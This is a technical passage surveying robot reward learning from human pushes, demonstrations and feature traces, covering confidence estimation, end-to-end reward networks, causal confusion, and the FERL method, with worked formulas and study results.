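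Bobu and colleagues built their 2018 method on evidence of this kind. They estimate the noisily rational model's β for each push, whereas earlier methods treated it as a constant. They then use the estimate to judge whether the push was about any feature on the robot's list.

The estimate depends on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, they could have achieved the same drop with much less force, so the drop was probably not what they were after. The method assumes that, among all the pushes u that would produce the same change in feature totals, people prefer gentler ones:

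P(u | feature change, β) ∝ exp(−β‖u‖²)

The robot first searches for u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. To turn the expression into a probability, it approximates the sum over all alternative pushes with a bell curve centred on u*. Taking logarithms gives

ln P(u) ≈ −β(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β + a constant

where k is the number of push dimensions. The expression is highest where its slope with respect to β is zero:

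−(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0

and solving for β gives the confidence estimate:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

On a real arm, the push is the set of torques at the joints, so k is 7 for an arm with seven joints. A simpler example of a push is a force with a sideways part and a downward part, so k is 2. If height is the only known feature, the smallest push with the same effect on height keeps the downward part and drops the sideways part.

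| Sideways | Down | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 104 | 4 | 2 / (2 × 100) = 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 / (2 × 1) = 1 |

Both people lower the cup by the same amount, but the robot is a hundred times more confident that the second one meant to.

The estimate β̂ depends on how hard a person pushes as well as on the direction. Someone who pushes 2 sideways and 4 down is pushing in the same direction as someone who pushes 1 sideways and 2 down, but their β̂ is 0.25 instead of 1. A forceful person may therefore look less purposeful than a gentle one. A value of β̂ means little by itself, so the robot needs examples of real pushes to compare it with.

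### From confidence to learning

Bobu and colleagues call a correction relevant if the person meant to change a feature that the robot has. They collected pushes whose purpose they knew, computed β̂ for each, and fitted one distribution to the relevant pushes and another to the irrelevant ones, separately for each feature. When a new push arrives, the robot uses Bayes' rule to turn its β̂ into a probability that the push is relevant. It then applies a scaled-down version of the push rule:

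θ' = θ + αp(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The fraction p lies between 0 and 1. If r is the probability that the push is relevant, then

p = rL₁ / (rL₁ + (1 − r)L₀)

L₁ = exp(θ'·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))) measures how well the new weights explain the change in features. L₀ measures how well pure noise around the planned path explains it. Because θ' appears on both sides of the equation, the robot solves it numerically.

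Suppose that in the collected examples a β̂ of 0.01 was nine times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, and that the robot considered both kinds equally likely beforehand. Then r is 10%. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, p is also 10%, and the sideways push from the first example raises the weight on closeness to the table by 0.1 instead of 1. When r is 100%, the formula reduces to the ordinary push rule.

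### The 2018 experiments

In an offline test, twelve people pushed a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. The arm did not learn from the pushes. The experimenters asked participants to use one push per run to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known different subsets of these features, so the same push could count as relevant in one calculation and irrelevant in another.

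Estimates were significantly higher for relevant pushes than for irrelevant ones (p = 0.0017). Those for irrelevant pushes were close to zero, while those for relevant pushes varied widely because some people were better at pushing in a useful direction. Irrelevant pushes also changed the known features by amounts too large to neglect, which is direct evidence that misattribution happens with real people and not only in invented examples. But the significance test compares averages, so it doesn't show how reliably a robot can judge a single push, which it has to do in practice.

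The user study also had 12 participants. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, it had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty motion and the desired one, practised, and then corrected the arm in two recorded rounds. They did this once with the ordinary push rule and once with the confidence estimate, in random order and without knowing how either worked. If a correction caused unwanted changes, they were supposed to correct those too.

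The researchers measured regret as the difference in feature totals between the desired motion and the actual one, rather than as a difference in reward. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the confidence estimate (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the estimate made no significant difference (p = 0.9991). A robot that ignored every push would also have avoided learning the wrong thing, but the robot with the confidence estimate did so without measurably losing its ability to learn from relevant pushes.

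In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot used the confidence estimate (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which limits what the robot wrongly learns from a misunderstood push but does not work out what the push was for.

The test was favourable in some respects, because participants corrected the cup's height and angle, and the data used to calibrate the estimate had included pushes of both kinds. The study does not show whether the same calibration would work for a feature nobody had thought to include, which is the situation a household robot would face.

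### The extension to demonstrations

In their 2020 article, Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to whole demonstrations. A robot can process these after the person has finished, so it has time to estimate the weights and β together. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two and updates them with Bayes' rule.

A small example shows why a missing feature leads to a low β. Suppose a person could have shown the robot any one of three motions, with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 under some setting of the weights.

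| β | Probability of the best motion | Probability of the middle motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

If the person shows the best motion, a high β explains it well, but if they show the middle one, a β of zero explains it best. When the demonstration is mediocre under every setting of the weights, the robot infers a low β for all of them. At β = 0, every setting predicts the demonstration equally well, so the robot's belief about the weights does not change.

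An underspecified feature may not lower β in this way, because the robot's list of features can still explain the input. To make values of β comparable, the researchers fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with a sample of 1,500 alternative motions. They say their method of choosing that sample worked well in practice but has no theoretical justification that they know of.

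Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature on the list? | From single demonstrations | From all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Correct weights, fairly high confidence |
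| Keep the arm away from their own body | No | Low confidence, no clear weights | Low confidence, no clear weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some confidently misread as avoiding the laptop, others given low confidence | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several plausible weights | Correct weights, reasonably high confidence |

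In the first two rows, the method works as its designers hoped. In the third, some people who steered around their own body also happened to stay far from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. In the fourth, the designers had defined the feature as the sum of the cup's distances from the table, so the ideal motion lowers the cup to the table immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot treated this as a mistake until it had several demonstrations.

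These are case studies rather than a controlled comparison, and the researchers settled on the robot's features after collecting the demonstrations. The article also reports the push experiments again with the same numbers as in 2018, so those results still come from one set of participants.

### What the estimate cannot settle

The robot estimates the same β̂ of 0.01 for someone who wants the cup lower but accidentally pushes it sideways as for someone who is steering it away from the laptop. In the first case, it discards a correction it could have learned from. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose their inputs. That assumption can be wrong even when people aren't clumsy. In the demonstrations near the table, people moved naturally, but the designers' formula didn't match their movements. In *Aligning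 Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) note that more data could average out the noise, but collecting it is expensive and doesn't suit a robot that has to decide during a motion. They recommend better models of human behaviour instead.

The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose a lamp hangs low over the table, and a person pushes the cup straight down so that it passes underneath. This push is the most efficient way to lower the cup, so ‖u‖² equals ‖u*‖² and β̂ is infinite. The robot concludes with complete confidence that the person wants cups near the table, and it keeps them low even in rooms without lamps. It could discover the error only from more input elsewhere, where the person lets the cup travel high. Bobu and colleagues regard this kind of error as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They propose collecting more varied human input until no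 single wrong explanation fits all of it, but leave open how a robot should ask for that input.

A robot that correctly ignores a push still carries coffee over the laptop, so the person has to push it again on every trip. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low for every setting of its weights. But the robot can't use an answer such as "stay away from the laptop" if it can't represent it, unless the person can also teach it the new feature. The 2018 study describes reduced learning as a first step, and says that the robot should ideally identify what is missing and add it to its model.

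Replacing the feature list with a more flexible model doesn't remove the problem. Bobu and colleagues stress that any model, including one that learns its features from data, can fail to capture the reason for some human actions. A more expressive model fails less often, but it is also better at finding some reward that explains whatever the person just did, so it takes more input to detect that it is wrong. For neural networks, Bobu and Peng describe a different warning sign, which is that several networks trained in the same way give different outputs for the same input. But if none of those networks receives the laptop's position, their outputs may all match and still send the cup over the laptop.

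## The case for learning the reward end to end

A robot that notices a missing feature can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a push, but it still can't learn what the push was meant to teach. Roboticists who favour end-to-end reward learning would include the laptop's position in the robot's state and train a neural network on the push. The robot could then learn to avoid the laptop even though nobody programmed a feature for it.

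Mehta and Losey argue for this position with the example of a factory robot arm. Somebody wants to teach the arm to attach a chair's legs, but its designers did not program features for the angle of a leg or the orientation of a chair. Mehta and Losey expect robots to keep encountering tasks like this, and they don't think users should have to engineer new features each time.

They would still include in the network's input any features designers already have, such as the cup's height. The network can then learn a reward that depends on height, on other parts of the state, or on both.

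### Comparing a motion with its neighbours

Mehta and Losey's unified method turns demonstrations, corrections and preferences into comparisons between motions. If a person guides the cup around the laptop, for example, the robot assumes that their path was better than the slightly different ones they could have taken.

The robot generates those nearby paths by deforming the person's trajectory ξ:

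ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

Here λ is a list of random numbers, one for each time step, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The matrix M keeps the bend smooth, as A⁻¹ does in the push rule. Mehta and Losey use M = (AᵀA)⁻¹, where A now measures acceleration by applying the pattern 1, −2, 1 to successive points. For a path with three points, the rows of M are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If λ is 0.2 m at the middle point and zero at the others, the middle point moves by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 m and its neighbours by 0.08 m. The person could plausibly have shown the resulting motion instead.

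The network scores every state on both trajectories, and the robot adds up the scores. It then applies the noisily rational model to the two totals:

P(ξ better than ξ̂) = exp(R(ξ)) / (exp(R(ξ)) + exp(R(ξ̂)))

The training loss is −ln P, which is small when the network scores the person's motion well above the deformed one. If the person's motion scores 2 and the deformed one scores 1, then P = e² / (e² + e) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

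| Score of the person's motion | Score of the deformed motion | P | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, and each comparison's effect is proportional to 1 − P. A comparison that the network ranks wrongly therefore has a large effect (0.73 in the first row), while one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost none (0.05 in the last).

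The robot repeats this with many deformations of each demonstration. It never has to sum over every trajectory the person could have shown, the impractical part of the noisily rational model. However, each demonstration then gives direct evidence only about motions close to it.

### Corrections, preferences and questions

A robot that learns feature weights from a push first estimates the whole trajectory that the push implies. Mehta and Losey's robot uses only the part of the motion that the person changed. If someone guides the arm away from a laptop for one second, the robot compares the person's motion with the same second of its own plan and with deformations of the person's motion. It trains the network to score the person's motion above both.

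When the robot learns from preferences, it compares only the motions that the person ranked, so a ranking of three motions gives three pairs. It can't assume that the chosen motion is better than similar motions, because the person may have picked the better of two bad ones.

The total loss is the sum of the three parts:

L = L_demonstrations + L_corrections + L_preferences

This sum corresponds to the product of likelihoods in the Bayesian method, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Designers can give one kind of input more influence by generating more comparisons from it, but Mehta and Losey gave all three equal importance. Their robot retrains after every new input.

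The three networks whose scores the robot averages all train on the same comparisons but start from different random parameters. They may therefore disagree about motions unlike any the person has shown or ranked, and the robot can use the disagreement to choose its next question. For a pair of motions, it calculates how much information it expects from the answer:

I = (1/m) Σᵢ Σ_θ P(i | θ) × log₂(m × P(i | θ) / Σ_θ' P(i | θ'))

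Here m is the number of networks, i runs over the two possible answers, and P(i | θ) is the probability that the network with parameters θ assigns to answer i. Suppose two of three networks assign a 90% probability to the person choosing the first motion, and the third assigns 10%. The expected information from the answer is then about 0.48 bits. As in the Bayesian method, it is zero when every network makes the same prediction.

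The robot then finds its motion by constrained optimisation, using the average score of the three networks. Mehta and Losey do this with sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler approximations to the problem.

### How the other end-to-end learners differ

The three end-to-end baselines in Mehta and Losey's experiments take different inputs from the unified method and produce their motions differently.

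| Method | Human input | What it learns | How it produces a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified method | Demonstrations, corrections, preferences | A reward | Constrained optimisation |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations, corrections | A policy | Follows the policy |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, corrections | A reward | Reinforcement learning |
| Atari method | Demonstrations, preferences | A policy, then a reward | Reinforcement learning |

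In behaviour cloning, the robot shows the motion it has learned and lets the person step in where it goes wrong. In the adversarial method, the robot optimises its learned reward, compares the resulting behaviour with the person's, and revises the reward. In the Atari method, the robot uses its first policy to produce sample motions, and the person chooses between them.

### The first simulation

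Fifteen simulated people taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup close to the table and, separately, to avoid passing over a laptop. Every method received six inputs. Behaviour cloning and the adversarial method got only demonstrations, the Atari method got two demonstrations and four preferences, and the full unified method got two inputs of each kind.

The unified method had significantly lower regret than all three of these competitors. It also beat six reduced versions of itself that used only one or two kinds of input. But the version that learned only from demonstrations did worse than behaviour cloning, and the one that learned only from corrections did about as well as behaviour cloning. So learning a reward was not enough to give the method its advantage. Mehta and Losey think corrections helped because the robot could retrain after each one, whereas it received the demonstrations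 all at once.

Mehta and Losey also tested a Bayesian learner, based on the work of Jeon and colleagues, that started with a complete list of the relevant features and learned their weights from the same mix of inputs. Its regret did not differ significantly from that of the unified method (p = 0.548). They conclude that their method can perform as well as one that knows the features in advance.

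The p-value doesn't show that the two methods perform equally well. It means only that a difference at least as large as the observed one would be common if they did, and such a difference may also be common if they don't. Suppose one learner does better for 60% of all simulated people, and an experimenter counts how many of 15 people each learner does better for. The count would reach significance at the usual 5% level only about 9% of the time. Mehta and Losey's test used the sizes of the regrets, so it was probably more sensitive, but it still tested for a difference. To show that the methods perform equally well, they would have needed to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter and show that the true difference is smaller. In their later tests with known and missing features, learners that had all the features sometimes did significantly better.

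### The user study

Mehta and Losey then recruited 15 people from their campus. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep away from them, and five taught it to scoop with a cup and pour at the goal. Each person trained the unified method and the three other end-to-end learners from scratch, in a balanced order. The numbers of inputs were the same as in the simulation. People could have corrected the robot when using behaviour cloning or the adversarial method, but after two demonstrations it was still so far from doing the task that they kept demonstrating.

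| | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial method | Atari method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower regret with the unified method: close to table | Not significant | Yes | Yes |
| Lower regret: away from person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower regret: scoop and pour | Not significant | Yes | Yes |
| Rated the unified robot a better learner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred to use the unified method in future | Not significant | Yes | Yes |

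Behaviour cloning was the closest competitor, and with five people per task the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. People didn't find giving feedback significantly easier with any of the methods. They also didn't report liking different types of feedback more with the unified method, although it was the only one that accepted all three.

Teaching took roughly ten minutes with the unified method and with behaviour cloning, including the time the robot needed to learn. It took more than 15 minutes on average with the other two methods, because the robot also had to train a policy. Mehta and Losey point out that this difference may partly explain why people preferred the faster methods.

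The study is good evidence that the unified method works better than two methods based on reinforcement learning when people give only six inputs. It didn't test a method with hand-written features, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with a feature list.

### What designers still have to supply

Learning a reward "from scratch" means learning it without hand-specified features, but the robot still starts with other knowledge. Someone has to build a system that locates the objects in the robot's state, and the planner needs a model of the robot's joints. In the user study, people also marked the goal at the start of each interaction. If the planner takes that mark as the end of the motion, the network doesn't have to learn where the cup should go.

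Designers also choose the shape and size of the deformations, and this choice affects what the robot learns. Suppose someone wants the cup as close to the table as possible but demonstrates a path 12 cm above it, because the arm is awkward to guide any lower. Some of the deformed paths will run at 8 cm, and the robot trains its network to score these below the demonstration even though the person would have preferred them. It does the same with paths at 16 cm, so the best height appears to be 12 cm. A preference for a path at 8 cm over one at 12 cm could correct this, which may be one reason the mixture of inputs did best.

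*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) avoids this assumption by treating a corrected motion as better than the robot's plan but not necessarily better than anything else. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse until the person stepped in, so if someone intervenes at the tenth time step, the eighth should score higher than the ninth. In tests on 876 corrections from 120 people, comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and comparisons from before it were good for predicting corrections. Using both worked well on the two tests, including for people whose data the network was not trained on. But the network's inputs were features computed relative to a possible goal, so the results are about how to learn from corrections, not whether to use features.

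Safety also depends on the designers. Mehta and Losey can't guarantee that their robot will learn motions that are safe around people unless designers add limits to the planner, such as a maximum speed or an area that the arm may not leave.

### Many rewards fit the same few inputs

The main objection to end-to-end learning is that a flexible network can fit a few inputs in too many ways. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that carries a mug along a curved path past a laptop and towards a person. The demonstrator may have wanted the robot to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, do both, or simply move in a curve.

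Comparing a demonstration with deformed versions of it does not settle whether the robot has learned to avoid the laptop or to avoid that part of the table. Each deformation moves the arm but leaves the laptop where it is, so the two rewards can give every motion in the scene the same score. Their losses are then identical, and adding more deformations won't separate them. The difference shows up when somebody moves the laptop, but not in the regret of the final motion in the original scene.

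Researchers call it causal confusion when a learner relies on something that happens to accompany the real cause of a person's choice. The learner then fails when the two no longer occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for causal confusion that arises while a robot learns a reward. Policies have the same problem. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. If the robot learns to reach for a position relative to the bowl, it will perform well until someone moves the bowl.

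### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 preferences for each of three simulated robot tasks, which were reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to optimise the learned reward and, for comparison, the true one.

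| Task | Correct on new preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The networks ranked new pairs of motions almost perfectly, but training on their rewards produced poor behaviour. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward was 45.0 for this spinning and 3.4 for the behaviour trained on the true reward, so reinforcement learning had optimised the learned reward successfully, and the reward itself was wrong.

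In the feeding task, a reward can be accurate on most of the training motions and still be wrong elsewhere. In most of those motions, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose d is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. Rewards of −|d| and −d are equal in front of the mouth, but −|d| is highest at the mouth, while −d keeps rising as the spoon moves past it.

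| Spoon position d (cm) | Correct reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, −d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards agree wherever d is positive, so comparisons made there can't distinguish them. Tien and colleagues' network learned something close to the second, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find such errors, because they give bad states unusually high scores.

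The researchers then varied the inputs. In the reaching task, performance improved greatly when they removed joint angles and speeds, which didn't directly affect the preferences. This is a difficulty for the end-to-end position, because a robot's state contains such raw measurements. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the network had misused a relevant one. When the researchers instead hid information about the food from the reward network, they recreated the missing-feature problem in the network's input. Success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

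Noise in the preferences made the behaviour worse without necessarily lowering accuracy. One network with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Engineers who compare learned rewards only by their accuracy on more data of the same kind could easily choose the wrong one.

These figures don't carry over directly to Mehta and Losey's robot. It plans from a fixed start, and often to a fixed goal, so it has less freedom to stray into unfamiliar states than a reinforcement learner trained for a million steps. But it also learns from six inputs instead of tens of thousands of preferences.

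### Tests and remedies since 2025

Reversing a correlation after training is a direct test for causal confusion. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training and always blue in the test. A standard reward network ranked 98% of the familiar pairs correctly but only 54% after the swap, close to guessing. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually scored the wrong cube higher.

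In the proposed remedy, ReCouPLe, people give a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents motions. This splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. The stricter version trains the first part to explain the choice and penalises any difference between the two motions' remainders. If the remainders differ by 2, the penalty is 2² = 4, before weighting.

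With images and four tasks, giving the network reasons raised accuracy in the swapped picking test from 53% to 96%. But in a pulling task without images, the strict version scored 86%, while a network that received no reasons scored 91%. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and real people may give vaguer reasons or leave out something that matters.

Masked IRL uses language to train the reward network to ignore irrelevant parts of the state. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the relevant numbers among the 19 in the robot's state. During training, the robot adds noise to each unmarked number and penalises any resulting change in the reward. If noise in the table's height changes a state's reward from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. The network can still learn to use a number that the language model wrongly left unmarked, if the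 demonstrations support it strongly enough. When the language model made mistakes, this penalty worked better than setting the unmarked numbers to zero.

Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network that received the instruction only as an extra input. On a real robot arm, it reduced average regret by 45%, and by 59% when the researchers supplied perfect masks. Two experts provided 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 different preferences for that experiment, so the experiment doesn't show what a network could learn from one person's six inputs. When instructions were ambiguous, such as "stay away" with no object, the language model used a demonstration to find the right meaning 76% of the time.

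People can also make the data less ambiguous. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup beside the laptop and trained networks on arm motions that moved away from both. None of the networks learned that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop out of its way, so that the arm's posture and path length could no longer explain the improvement. This time, one network whose inputs included hand-designed measurements of the arm's position relative to each object learned roughly the right region to avoid. Networks that had to learn these relations from the scene's geometry marked too wide an area. The researchers generated the examples themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would naturally correct a robot this way.

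Rebalancing the training data helped a real robot whose policy had learned a misleading association. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background during training, and the robot succeeded in only 44% of tests with that background. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that caused the failures, and rebalancing the dataset raised success to 84%. The experiment involved a policy rather than a reward, but it shows that misleading associations also affect physical robots.

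Going back to a weighted sum doesn't remove causal confusion either. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a linear reward and still has to handle demonstrations that could mean "avoid laptops" or "keep liquids away from electronics". The robot uses a language model to infer the broader intention, then uses that intention to decide which new objects to treat like the ones in training.

Some tasks remain hard for a network to learn even when its inputs contain all the necessary information. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried collecting more preferences, using larger networks, making the answers error-free and removing irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed. It did much better once they added a single input recording whether it had just completed a scratch. They suggest that future work look for ways to learn such high-level features.

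## The case for keeping features and adding the missing ones

Tien and colleagues could add the input their scratching robot needed because they already knew what it was. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, they also know what the robot is missing. Some roboticists would therefore keep the short feature list and have the person teach the missing feature directly.

Bobu and colleagues made this argument in their 2022 article. They consider demonstrations a poor way to teach features, because each one has to show the robot both what matters and how to trade those things off. If the robot already had a feature for distance from the laptop, a single demonstration could be enough. They would therefore have the person teach the missing feature first, and then how much it counts. The robot keeps its existing features and the fast learning they allow.

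### From a push to a request for help

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) uses the confidence estimate β̂, which is low when the robot's features explain a push badly. If β̂ falls below 0.1, the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a feature. In the earlier example, the mostly sideways push (β̂ = 0.01) would trigger a request, and the mostly downward one (β̂ = 1) would lead to an ordinary weight update.

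Bobu and colleagues have people teach a feature through feature traces, in which the person moves the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop and leads it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. Bobu and colleagues rejected the alternative of having the person give a number for closeness at each of many arm positions, because the robot would need a very large set of numbers and people are unreliable at putting exact values on what they want.

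A trace doesn't have to look like the task. It can start with the cup above the laptop, where nobody wants it, and it doesn't have to end at the goal. This is useful because traces take the robot through bad states that a good demonstration avoids. They also rank individual states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a whole motion.

### What the robot learns from a trace

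Suppose a trace has n + 1 states, s₀ to sₙ. The person has not said how much the feature falls at each step, only that it keeps falling, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The first state forms a pair with each of the n states after it, the second with n − 1, and so on:

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

A trace of four states gives six pairs. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650.

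Those pairs contain less information than their number suggests. If the feature falls at every step, the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply all the others. The extra pairs still help when the person's hand is unsteady. If the arm drifts back towards the laptop for one step, that pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, but most pairs of states further apart are still correctly ordered.

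A small neural network maps the raw state to the feature's value φ. For each pair of states, FERL uses the same loss as Mehta and Losey's method, but compares the feature values of the two states instead of the rewards of two motions. The loss is −ln P(s above s'), where P(s above s') is the probability, under the noisily rational formula, that state s has a higher feature value than state s'.

The network has to order states correctly across traces as well as within each one. Suppose one trace starts 10 cm above the laptop and another starts 40 cm above it. The network could assign values that fall from 5 to 3 along the first trace and from 2 to 0 along the second. Every pair of states within a trace would be in the right order, but a cup at a safe distance at the end of the first trace (3) would count as closer to the laptop than a cup directly above it at the start of the second (2).

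FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. For each pair of starts, and each pair of ends, it adds a second loss:

−ln P(s above s') − ln P(s' above s)

This loss is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal. For the two starts in the example, with values of 5 and 2, it is 3.10, so training moves the values closer together. Ten traces give only 90 of these pairs, compared with thousands of ordered pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from dominating training, Bobu and colleagues used each of the 90 several times and multiplied their loss by ten.

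Some features don't fall steadily from their highest value to their lowest along any path. For these, the person can tell the robot that a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, for example at 50%.

### Adding the feature to the list

Once the network is trained, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then applies the ordinary push rule, using the longer list, to the push it could not explain.

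The earlier sideways push raised the total for closeness to the table by 0.2 and, with a step size of 5, wrongly raised that feature's weight by 1. Suppose the robot now also has a feature for closeness to the laptop, and the same push lowered that feature's total from 2.4 to 2.0. FERL updates only the weight of the feature whose total changed most, so the weight on closeness to the laptop becomes 0 + 5 × (2.0 − 2.4) = −2, and the weight on closeness to the table stays at 0. The arm returns to where it was before the lesson and continues on a path that avoids the laptop.

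A person can also use FERL before the robot starts work. The robot begins with no features. The person teaches it one feature at a time, then gives a few demonstrations from which it learns the weights.

FERL relies on β̂, so it makes mistakes when that estimate is wrong. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes clumsily may have to teach a feature that the robot already has. In the low-hanging lamp example, the robot is completely confident in the wrong explanation, so it never asks for help. Bobu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 without much tuning. They report how well the robot learned features and rewards, but not how often it asked for help unnecessarily or failed to ask when it needed to.

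### Six features on a real arm

An expert who knew how the algorithm worked taught six features to a seven-joint arm so that the researchers could find out how many traces a feature needs.

| Feature | What it measures | Traces collected |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | 20 |
| Cup | How far the cup is from upright | 20 |
| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 0.3 m | 20 |
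| Moved laptop | The same, tested with the laptop in a new place | 40 |
| Person | Closeness to a person, with a wider zone in front than at the sides | 20 |
| Two objects | Closeness to either object and, less strongly, to the line between them | 40 |

They trained networks on random subsets of these traces and tested them on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The network learned the table and laptop features well from four traces, but needed more for complex features. With ten traces, the learned values closely resembled the true ones for most features, but for the two objects the network learned only the general shape. Across the six features, errors fell as the number of traces grew, and the results depended less on which traces the network received.

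These results depended on choosing the network's inputs carefully. The robot's state contained 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and the objects, and nine for the orientation of its hand. Training on all 36 was surprisingly difficult because the network picked up misleading correlations between them. The problem was worst for the features involving the person and the moved laptop. The researchers therefore reported results for networks that received only positions or only orientations, so somebody had to know which of the two each feature needed.

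The researchers also tried to automate that choice. The robot briefly trained one network on each kind of input, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. It chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. Even with positions alone, the network learned the finer structure of the two-object feature only when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, leaving nine numbers for the positions of the hand and the two objects. So teaching features separately does not prevent causal confusion, but it lets engineers look for the problem in one feature at a time.

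### Twelve people with a mouse

The researchers had planned to test the method with people guiding the real arm, but because of the pandemic, 12 people dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead. In one place the article describes all 12 as having technical backgrounds, and in another only most of them. They watched an instruction video, practised on one feature and saw how well the robot had learned it. Each then gave ten traces for each of the table, laptop and person features.

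The features participants taught were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network's output (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), but Bobu and colleagues don't claim that the two groups taught equally well. Participants generally believed they had taught the robot successfully. There was less evidence that they found the process intuitive, and one found it "frustrating doing that with a mouse". Those who taught all three features better than average were more confident of success even before they saw the results, so people may have some sense of when they have taught a feature badly.

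The experimenters told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of its values. At home, a person would have to work out what had bothered them about the robot's motion and how to show it. Bobu and colleagues think it is fair to assume that people who push a robot know what they are trying to correct. But they concede that people may not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort. Hard limits, where the value jumps instead of falling gradually, may also be awkward to show with traces.

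A badly taught feature can also do harm, because the robot builds its reward on it. When people teach several features badly, the robot may do no better than if it had learned end to end. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could check a new feature by testing whether the longer list explains the person's input. This test would be too lenient if it used β̂. Adding a feature, even a useless one, can raise β̂ but never lower it, because the smallest push with the same effect then has to meet one more condition. Their other suggestion, showing the person what the robot has learned and letting them reject it, avoids this problem.

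### Learning features from similarity

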